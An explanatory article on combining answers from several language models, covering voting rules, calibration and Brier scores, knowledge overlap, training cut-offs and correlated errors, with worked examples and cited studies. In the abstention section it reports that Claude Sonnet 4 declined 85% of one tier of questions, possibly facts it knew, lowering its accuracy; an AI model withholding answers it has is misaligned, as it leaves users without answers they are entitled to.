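# Panels of different language models: how differing knowledge and confidence scales affect the reliability of the combined answer

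## What a panel of models is and how its reliability is measured

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program trained on a great deal of text that answers questions in ordinary language. Its answers are sometimes wrong, and it can answer the same question differently on two tries. A common remedy is to ask several times and merge the answers. A panel is a group of model runs whose answers to the same question are merged into one. The runs can all come from one model (a single-model panel) or from different models (a mixed panel), which know different things and express confidence in different ways.

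Suppose a user asks five models for the capital of Côte d'Ivoire. The right answer is Yamoussoukro, the official capital since 1983, but Abidjan is far larger and was the capital before. Three models answer Abidjan, with confidence scores of 60%, 55% and 50%. Two answer Yamoussoukro, with scores of 90% and 85%. A confidence score is an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. The model can state it, or software can compute it from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced.

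The system now has to choose a rule for combining the answers. A plurality vote returns the answer that most members gave, even if they are fewer than half, and here that is Abidjan, three to two. A weighted vote gives some members more weight than others; if each vote weighs as much as its confidence score, Yamoussoukro wins by 1.75 to 1.65. Taking the single most confident answer also gives Yamoussoukro, but relies on one model. Averaging needs a probability from every member for every candidate. If the three Abidjan models put the rest of their probability on Yamoussoukro, the five models give it 90%, 85%, 50%, 45% and 40%, so averaging returns Yamoussoukro with a probability of 62%.

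Three of the four rules produce the correct answer to this question, but only because the two models that answered correctly also reported the higher confidence scores. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer would receive the same weight whether it was right or wrong.

### Copies of one model and different models

The members of a single-model panel differ only by chance. A language model writes by drawing each word at random from a list of weighted candidates, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) name two further sources of variation in forecasting systems: the documents a search happens to retrieve, and small numerical differences in the computation that operators generally cannot switch off.

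*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, the best-known single-model method. The user prompts the model to reason step by step, samples several lines of reasoning, and takes the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B was right 56.5% of the time with one line of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote of 40, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which also reports that returns diminish beyond about 40 samples.

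Repeated sampling can improve accuracy only up to a limit, because with enough samples the vote returns whichever answer the model gives most often. That answer can be right even when the model is usually wrong. If 30% of its samples are right and the other 70% are spread over many different errors, a large enough vote returns the right answer. If 45% of the samples give the same wrong answer, more samples only make the vote more likely to return it.

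A mixed panel can exceed that ceiling because its members differ in training data, training method and size. One model may have learned a fact that another lacks, and models may differ in the wrong answer they give most often. Aitchison and colleagues at the London forecasting company Mantic argue that a second sample from one model correlates so closely with the first that it adds only a fraction of what an equally skilled but different model would add. However, weaker models also get votes, so a mixed panel can do worse than its best member alone.

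Mixed panels are already used for answering questions, grading and labelling, and forecasting. Microsoft's Council, a feature of its Researcher agent announced on the company's blog in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), runs an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model on the same question, and a third model then summarises where the two reports agree and diverge. The user still sees both reports in full, so the merging is only partial, and Microsoft limits the feature to customers in its early-access programme. For grading and labelling, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published rules of behaviour, and took the majority verdict. Any two judges agreed only about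 70% of the time. For forecasting, Mantic's best five-sample panel, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, combined two samples from an open model that Mantic had trained further on forecasting questions with one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Mantic chose and scored that line-up on the same past tournament questions, so the result is somewhat inflated.

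### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made the classic case for voting in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern form. An odd number of voters choose between two alternatives, one of them correct, and the majority decides. Every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The votes are independent, which means that learning whether one voter is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

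Take five independent voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The sum is 0.837, so a majority vote of five voters who are each right 70% of the time is right about 84% of the time. With nine such voters, it is right 90% of the time. But if each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than any single member.

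A mixed panel of language models breaks most of these assumptions. Many questions have more than two possible answers, which can help because wrong votes may scatter. The members also differ in accuracy. More seriously, their votes are not independent, even when the models never see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that human voters are independent just because they don't communicate. People who never talk still err together when they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. For language models, the obvious common cause is overlapping training text. If much of the web treats Abidjan as the capital of Côte d'Ivoire, models from five different companies may all have learned the mistake.

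Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect in a panel of nine models from seven model families. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts from independent voters of the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time, and estimates that the nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters.

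The theorem's two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. If we consider one question at a time, with everything misleading about it held fixed, the remaining variation between voters may well be independent, but on a misleading question most voters are more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. A panel made up of runs of a single model shows it clearly. Suppose a model always answers the same 70% of questions correctly and always fails on the other 30%. Its runs on any given question are formally independent, and its average accuracy is 70%. A vote of five runs is still right on only 70% of questions, because voting helps only where the model's answers vary between runs. If each run instead had an independent 70% chance of being right on every question, the vote would be right on 84%.

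### A right answer and a trustworthy confidence score

A panel's reliability can mean either how often its merged answer is right or how well its reported confidence indicates which answers are right. Informative confidence helps a user know when to act on an answer and when to check it. Accuracy measures how often the answer is right, but assessing confidence takes several measures because it can be good or bad in more than one way.

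In the invented table below, panels A and B give the same five answers, three of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Question | Merged answer | Confidence of panel A | Confidence of panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | right | 97% | 60% |
| 3 | right | 95% | 60% |
| 4 | wrong | 88% | 60% |
| 5 | wrong | 86% | 60% |

A panel is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Panel B is calibrated because it always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Panel A is equally accurate but reports 93% confidence on average, so it is badly overconfident.

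The usual summary of this mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |mean confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

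Panel A has three answers in the top bin, with mean confidence 0.97 and accuracy 1, for a gap of 0.03. Its two answers in the next bin have mean confidence 0.87 and accuracy 0, for a gap of 0.87. Its ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.37, while panel B's ECE is zero. ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all five answers were in one wide bin, panel A's ECE would be 0.33. Real evaluations need far more than five answers to give a meaningful ECE.

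Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute values. This measure reverses the order of the two panels. Panel A scores every right answer above every wrong one, while panel B's scores do not separate them at all.

An accuracy-rejection curve shows this difference. The evaluator withholds the least confident answers one by one and plots the accuracy of those that remain. Panel A starts at 60%, rises to 75% once question 5 is withheld, reaches 100% once question 4 is withheld too, and stays there. Panel B's scores are all tied, so the evaluator can only withhold answers at random, and accuracy stays at 60% on average. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses the area under this curve as its main test of a panel's confidence. As a simple average of the five points, the area is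 87% for panel A and 60% for panel B. Panel A is therefore much more useful to an organisation that can send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, although its stated probabilities would be misleading on every wrong answer if used directly in a cost calculation.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Forecasters apply the same formula to the stated probability of an event and whether the event happened. Lower scores are better, and stating the true chance of being right gives the best expected score. If that chance is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Panel A scores 0.30 and panel B 0.24. A panel that reported 50% for every answer would score 0.25, so panel A does worse than a panel whose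 confidence carries no information, even though panel A ranks its answers perfectly.

Panel A's ranking is still useful. If the panel kept its three high scores and lowered its scores for the two wrong answers to 15% and 10%, the order would not change, but the Brier score would fall to 0.007. The ECE would be 0.07, slightly worse than panel B's zero. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about forecasts, that a lower ECE does not guarantee a lower Brier score. A panel can get an ECE of zero by reporting its overall accuracy every time, but the user then can't tell which answers are more likely to be right.

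Poor calibration is generally easier to fix than poor discrimination, because a function fitted on questions with known answers can adjust the scores without changing their order. Elahi and colleagues use temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score, log(p/(1−p)), by the same constant. The function has to suit the error, though. Temperature scaling can pull an inflated score down towards 50% but never below it, and panel A's wrong answers should score well below 50%.

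The Brier score also makes it possible to calculate exactly how much averaging helps. Aitchison and colleagues cite a 1994 identity showing that the squared error of an averaged probability equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their probabilities. In the Côte d'Ivoire example, the five probabilities for Yamoussoukro have a mean squared error of 0.189 and a variance of 0.045, and their average, 62%, has an error of 0.144. The improvement over the members' mean error comes entirely from their disagreement. The best member still did better than the average, since the model that gave Yamoussoukro 90% had an error of only 0.01.

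## How far the knowledge of different models overlaps

A mixed panel can draw on more facts than its best member only if another member has learned facts that the best one hasn't. To measure how often this happens, researchers first have to establish which facts each model has learned. They ask the same question repeatedly, because a single answer may be a lucky guess or a one-off error.

Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, drew eight answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. They labelled a fact known to a model if at least 75% of its answers were right, weak if at least 25% but less than 75% were, and unknown otherwise. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the facts it can reliably produce and those it cannot. When the researchers drew fresh answers from one model on about 5,000 facts, 99% of the unknown labels and 93%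 of the known labels stayed the same, but only 60% of the weak ones did.

### Shared ignorance and partly shared knowledge

Aijaz and colleagues applied this test to 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia. They put each question in Arabic and in English to five models that anyone can download and run: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The share of facts a model did not know ranged from 67% to 93%, depending on the model and the language. Even among the tenth of facts with the most-viewed subjects, it was at least 58% for every model.

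The researchers compared pairs of models using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts in both models' sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Across the nine pairs of models from different families, the sets of unknown facts overlapped by 0.75 to 0.91, but the sets of known facts overlapped by only 0.16 to 0.61. The lowest figure comes from the Arabic questions, while the known sets in English overlapped by at least 0.36. If two models know equally many facts, an overlap of 0.16 means that each knows about 28% of what the other knows, and an overlap of 0.61 means about 76%.

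The contrast is smaller than it looks, because two very large sets overlap heavily by chance. Suppose two models each know 200 facts out of 1,000 and, for simplicity, no fact counts as weak. If their knowledge were independent, they would both know 40 of the same facts. The table compares that case with one in which they share 100.

| Known facts in common | Overlap of known sets | Overlap of unknown sets | Facts known to at least one model |
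|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (chance) | 0.11 | 0.67 | 360 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 300 |

The unknown sets overlap more than the known sets in both rows, even where the models are unrelated. Sharing 60 more facts triples the overlap of the known sets but raises the overlap of the unknown sets by only a sixth. The real models follow the same pattern. In the Arabic comparison, the known sets overlapped 5 to 12 times as much as expected by chance, and the unknown sets only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much. Relative to chance, then, the models share knowledge more strongly than ignorance, despite the paper's title.

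When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's list of unknown facts to predict another's, 76% to 99% of the predictions were right. Much of that accuracy comes from how common unknown facts are, since predicting "unknown" every time would have been only 4 to 22 percentage points less accurate. Still, if one member of a panel lacks an obscure fact, the others probably lack it too, so looking it up is a better remedy than polling more models.

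If one model covers a fact, another model is far more likely to cover it than to cover an average fact. A calculation that treats the models' knowledge as independent therefore overestimates how much a second model adds. In the table, this calculation gives 360 facts for the pair, which actually covers 300. The actual total is still 50% more than either model covers alone.

What people write about probably explains both patterns. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on rare facts and argues that a model learns a fact if enough of its training documents state that fact. The fame of the subject is not enough. For prominent institutions and places, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time, because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't mention when it opened. Models trained on much the same web text will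 share such gaps. Aijaz and colleagues suggest that facts with only a few mentions are learned in some training runs and missed in others, which would explain why models know different facts. This remains a conjecture because they observed the models' answers but not the training data.

Some of the overlap in what the models don't know may also come from the test, because a badly worded question or an incomplete list of accepted answers makes a fact look unknown to every model. The automatic grader was wrong on roughly 5% to 13% of answers, mostly because it rejected correct ones. However, none of the 1,500 reference answers checked against the source text contradicted it. A more basic limit is that the test uses deliberately rare facts from one culture and the models are open ones of moderate size. The figures are weak evidence about everyday questions, which most models answer correctly.

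Li measured the overlap for larger commercial models on 400 rare facts, with one answer per question. The facts that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got right overlapped by 0.56, and those that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got right overlapped by 0.59. The overlap was 0.84 for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which appear to be the same model run in different ways. Models from different companies therefore differ more in which facts they can recall than two versions of one model do, although the gap is smaller than the lowest figures for the open models would suggest. Larger models know more of these facts, and large sets of known facts overlap more by chance, as do large sets of unknown facts.

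### What a perfect choice among the answers would achieve

Oracle accuracy is the usual measure of how much a whole panel knows, which pairwise overlap does not show. It is the share of questions on which at least one member is right, and so the score of a hypothetical oracle that picks the right answer whenever any member gives it. No rule that chooses among the members' answers can score higher.

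Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, calculated an oracle figure for 32 model configurations on 1,094 questions about obscure facts that reliable sources disagree on. For instance, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model recalls a fact completely if its response contains all the documented answers and nothing false, and partially if it gives only some of them. It fails if it gives none or adds a wrong one.

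The best single model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, recalled 52.4% of the facts completely. The oracle, which takes the best answer to each question from any configuration, reached 81.2%. No configuration gave a complete answer to the remaining 206 questions. Kimi K3 failed outright on 2.4% of questions, and the oracle on none. The researchers also built up the pool by adding the configuration that helped most at each step, and the gains ended after 23 configurations.

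The large gain of 29 percentage points overstates the benefit of mixing models because it compares 32 attempts with one. Kimi K3 would also have recalled more facts if an oracle had picked the best of 32 samples from it, and the difference between the two oracles' results would be a fairer measure of the other models' knowledge. A real panel also has to identify the complete answer without an oracle.

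The 81.2% figure is too low in one respect, because the oracle returns only a single model's response. It gets no credit when one model gives 26 August and another gives 27 August, although a panel that listed both dates would have the complete answer. The 206 unsolved questions may therefore include some that the models could answer together, though Pan and colleagues describe these questions as a limitation that the models share.

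### When one member knows and four do not

The gap between oracle accuracy and the accuracy of a vote is widest on questions that few of the models can answer. Suppose five models are asked when a small museum opened, and only one of them knows. Whether the vote returns the right date then depends on how the other four answer. The last column of the table shows the results of a stricter rule, which returns an answer only if at least three of the five models agree on it.

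| What the other four do | Votes for the right year | Most votes for any wrong year | Plurality vote | Three-of-five rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess four different years | 1 | 1 | Five-way tie | No answer |
| Two guess the same year, two guess others | 1 | 2 | Wrong year | No answer |
| Abstain | 1 | 0 | Right year | No answer |

If the four guess different years, the right answer has one chance in five of winning a random tie-break. If any two guess alike, it loses, although Li found that models from different companies rarely give the same wrong answer to a question about an obscure fact. If all four abstain, the single informed vote decides the matter. (A weighting scheme that gave the informed member more votes could also rescue it.)

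It is possible to calculate how much abstention helps. Suppose each uninformed member guesses with probability q and otherwise abstains, independently of the rest, and no two guesses coincide. If g members guess, the right answer is one of g + 1 tied answers and wins with probability 1/(g + 1). Averaged over the possible values of g, its chance of winning is:

P(right) = (1 − (1 − q)⁵) ÷ 5q

With one informed member on the panel, the result is 20% if the other members always guess. It rises to 39% if they say they don't know half the time, and to 82% if they do so nine times in ten.

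This works only if the informed member answers. If all five members abstain half the time whether or not they know the answer, the right answer wins about 19% of the time, slightly less often than if none abstained. The panel needs members that abstain more often when they do not know the answer than when they do.

The three-of-five rule never returns the right year in this example. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, score five-model panels under a plurality vote and under several such thresholds. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles*, varied the threshold and found that very strict ones made the answers much more trustworthy, with relatively modest losses in accuracy and in the number of questions answered. Those losses are worth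 accepting where a person can handle the unanswered questions. But a strict threshold also discards every fact that only one member knows, which is the knowledge a mixed panel was supposed to add.

### How much models differ in admitting ignorance

Models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity, and no model got more than about 28% of the hardest tier right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 72% of those questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered only 10% wrongly, so it must have declined to answer at least three in five. On a panel of the two, GPT-5.5 would cast about seven times as many wrong votes on such questions as Claude Opus 4.8. How often models decline can also change between generations from one company. GPT-4.1 mini answered 83% of the hardest questions wrongly, and GPT-5 mini 6%.

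Language matters as well. Aijaz and colleagues counted how often a model hedged on facts unknown to it, for example by saying it did not know. The table gives the share of these facts on which the model hedged in at least one of the eight answers, so the rate for a single answer is lower.

| Model | Arabic questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
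| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

A panel of these five models would behave differently in Arabic and English even on questions that none of them had the knowledge to answer in either language. In Arabic, Qwen and Llama would sometimes decline to answer, and the result would then depend on gpt-oss and the two Gemma models, which usually guess. In English, nearly all the models would guess. An operator who tested the panel in one language could not rely on the same behaviour in the other.

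Frequent abstention is not evidence of good judgement either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Over all tiers, the share of right answers fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. The newer model may still hold many of the facts it would not state, though Li could not test this directly. Refusals also distort measurements of overlap. The right answers of these two models overlapped by only 0.14 on the 400 rare facts, far less than the overlap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, most likely because Claude Sonnet 4 refused so often. Larger or more accurate models were not reliably better at abstaining in *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that they should not answer.

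The wording of a question can itself cause a model to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compared the same questions with and without "Unknown" among the possible answers. On one set of formal logic problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 78.4% of the time without that option. When the option was added, the model chose it on 42.4% of the problems. Since the model had been wrong on only 21.6%, it must have abandoned right answers on about a fifth of the set. On school science questions, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time. Depending on the task, an operator who invites abstention to protect the informed member may therefore cause that member to abstain too.

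A model can miss a vote for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), ten models worked on forensic tasks, and many runs ended before the model had submitted an answer to every question. The share of questions left unanswered ranged from 25.3% for Qwen3.6-27B to 96.6% for GPT-OSS-20B. Software that took every missing answer to mean the model didn't know would be wrong, and the models that finished their work would dominate the vote whether or not they knew more.

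### Different training cut-off dates

The members of a mixed panel usually have different cut-offs, the dates at which their training data ends. This creates a harder version of the one-against-four problem. Members that lack a fact tend to give different answers, but out-of-date members tend to agree because they all learned the answer that used to be right.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the cut-off of Llama 2 as September 2022, Mistral 7B as September 2023, Llama 3.1 as December 2023 and Qwen 2.5 as June 2024. Alexander Stubb succeeded Sauli Niinistö as president of Finland in March 2024. If these four models were asked who the president is, and each answered from what was true at its cut-off, three would name Niinistö and only Qwen 2.5 would name Stubb. A majority vote would therefore give the outdated answer, and adding more models with cut-offs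 before March 2024 would widen the margin.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often out-of-date majorities outvote a newer model, but evidence on single models suggests that the risk is real. Among the six models in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Llama 2, which had the earliest cut-off, gave the most outdated answers, partly because more of the test questions concerned years after its training. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of world events, found that accuracy dropped for events from 2023 to 2025, around or after the models' cut-offs, but also that most models refused more of those questions. Refusals would keep outdated answers out of a panel's vote, but a model is probably more likely to refuse a question about an event missing from its training data than one about an office whose previous holder is well covered there.

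Stated cut-off dates are an unreliable guide to which panel member has the most recent knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend up to a few months past its stated date, and that some developers publish no date. The dates models give when asked are even less reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared these self-reported dates with tests of the models' knowledge. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave its cut-off as November 2023 and a version of DeepSeek-V3 gave September 2023, but the tests placed the end of their knowledge at May 2024 and July 2024 respectively. An operator who trusted the model reporting the later date would have chosen the one with the older knowledge.

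Even a correct cut-off date describes the training data as a whole, not any particular fact. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models with a cut-off around 2023 on 18 facts that change regularly, wording each question in three ways. Some answers were current and others were years old, and the result could depend on the wording. The model with the latest cut-off may therefore have outdated information on a given fact.

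Cut-off dates seem to matter much less when the models work from a text the user supplies. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from several providers score the same transcripts of companies' earnings calls on measures such as sentiment. Across 21 pairs of providers, the gap between cut-off dates was uncorrelated with how closely the scores agreed (correlation coefficient 0.00). The scores were judgements about tone and content with no single right answer, so the study does not show that a supplied document would correct an outdated fact. But it suggests that older models are less of a problem in a panel that reads from a current source than in one that answers from memory.

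## How often different models make the same mistake

A vote corrects one model's error only if enough of the other models don't repeat it. Models can share an error in a weak sense, by getting the same question wrong, or in a strong sense, by giving the same wrong answer. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-option questions and each gets 30 wrong. They have 15 of these questions in common, and on 9 of those 15 they choose the same wrong option. If a third model joins the panel and gets all 15 right, the right answer loses the vote two to one on the 9 questions. On the other 6, all three answers differ, so a random tie-break picks the right one a third of the time.

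Tieman and Markou calculate the overlap between two models by multiplying two rates. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 45 questions. Both are wrong on 15 of these (33%), and they give the same wrong answer on 9 of those 15 (60%). Multiplying the two rates gives an overlap of 20%, the share of the 45 questions on which comparing the two answers would reveal no disagreement.

The format of a question strongly affects how often models give the same wrong answer. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. An open-ended question has many, and Li found that models from different companies rarely give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Most measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests, which lie between these extremes.

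### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It used the published answers from two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Stanford University's Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement if models picked wrong options at random |
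|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random picks would. Random picks would agree less often on the Hugging Face questions because most have ten options, while Helm's have four.

A regression then estimated how much each characteristic of a pair added to its rate of agreement on questions both models got wrong, with the other characteristics held constant. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was about 13.5 points higher than that of two average models, compared with 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

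More accurate models can share fewer mistakes in total, even if they agree more often when both are wrong, because they make fewer mistakes. If two models are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, they share a mistake on 10% of the test. If two better models are both wrong on 5% and give the same wrong answer on 80% of those, they share a mistake on 4%. But a larger fraction of the better models' joint errors would go unnoticed, because the models would disagree less often when both were wrong.

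Some apparently different models are nearly identical. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, add an index of similarity that counts agreement on right and wrong answers together. The index, CAPA, corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

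CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.7² + 0.3² ÷ 3 = 52% of them. If they actually agree on 76%, their CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. An older index, error consistency, records only whether each model is right, so two different wrong answers count as agreement. CAPA can also use the probabilities the models give to the options, so two models that give 51% and 49% to the same option count as nearly alike even if their top choices differ.

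Goel and colleagues used this index to compare 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity still rose with accuracy, so shared developers cannot explain the trend.

The chance levels in both studies are probably too low, because they assume that every wrong option is equally tempting. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks and found that wrong answers from two different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as that assumption predicts. They therefore estimated chance agreement on each question from the wrong answers of the other models in the study. On their scale, 0 means no more shared wrong answers than expected and 1 means complete agreement. When pairs of models were ranked by a statistical measure of how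 similar their writing was, the most similar fifth averaged 0.167 and the least similar fifth averaged 0.086. Even the least similar pairs thus shared more wrong answers than tempting options alone would produce, although the scale does not correct for some questions being harder than others.

High confidence does little to rule out a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. When models from the two companies chose the same wrong option, GPT-4.1's average confidence was about 85% and Claude's was about 78%. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. The sample is too small to establish how much of the agreement exceeds chance, and one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, was not statistically significant.

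### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Error correlation can be turned into a number of effective votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the panel. The calculation starts by recording each model's result on each question as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two models' records, φ, is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For the two models above, which are each wrong on 30% of questions and both wrong on 15%, it is:

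φ = (0.15 − 0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.29

Now take k members with the same error rate p, and look at how the share of members that are wrong varies between questions. For independent members, the variance of this share is p(1 − p) ÷ k. Correlation makes the members fail in clusters, which increases the variance to:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) ÷ k

A panel of m independent voters with the same error rate has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the formula, in which φ is the mean correlation over all pairs:

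effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli measured a mean correlation of 0.391 among the nine models in his main test, which made them equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The table applies the same formula and correlation to panels of other sizes.

| Members | Effective votes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 21 | 2.38 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

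A panel is equivalent to at most 1 ÷ φ independent votes, however many models it has, where φ is the correlation between the models' errors. Five models provide about 90% as many equivalent votes as nine. Reducing the correlation would help more than adding models, since nine models with a correlation of 0.20 would be equivalent to 3.5 independent votes.

### Nine models on four tasks

The nine models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli gave them 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI contains the sentence pairs described earlier, and SNLI uses different sentences for the same task. In AlphaNLI, the models chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench they chose the better of two responses to a user. For comparison, he simulated a panel whose members made the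 same kinds of error at the same rates but voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best member | Simulated independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the three language-inference datasets, the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what voting would achieve if the members' errors were independent. The panel was clearly less accurate than its best member on every dataset except MNLI, where it was 0.2 points more accurate. On MNLI, voting was still 4.5 points more accurate than picking a member at random, which would be right on 67.5% of items on average. An operator also needs labelled answers to find out which member is best.

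The MNLI results show both senses of a shared error. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The 29 items were the panel's only wrong unanimous verdicts and made up 9.1% of all its unanimous verdicts.

Models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than models from different developers, with mean correlations of 0.44 and 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same-developer average comes from just two pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, so it is weak evidence about developers in general. On RewardBench the difference was larger, at 0.11. Keeping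 only the best model from each developer left seven models worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the 2.09 of an average group of seven, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

Changing the prompt, the order of the labels or the temperature had almost no effect on the MNLI panel. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Removing a member raised accuracy in six of the nine cases. The largest gain was 1.3 points, when Kohli dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

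He also tested whether a better voting rule could recover the loss. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each member's error rates from how the members agree, without using the right answers, did 1.3 points worse than a majority vote on MNLI and 0.8 points better on AlphaNLI. Weighting each vote by the member's accuracy on labelled items gained at most 0.2 points. Neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. A method that also took the correlations into account gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

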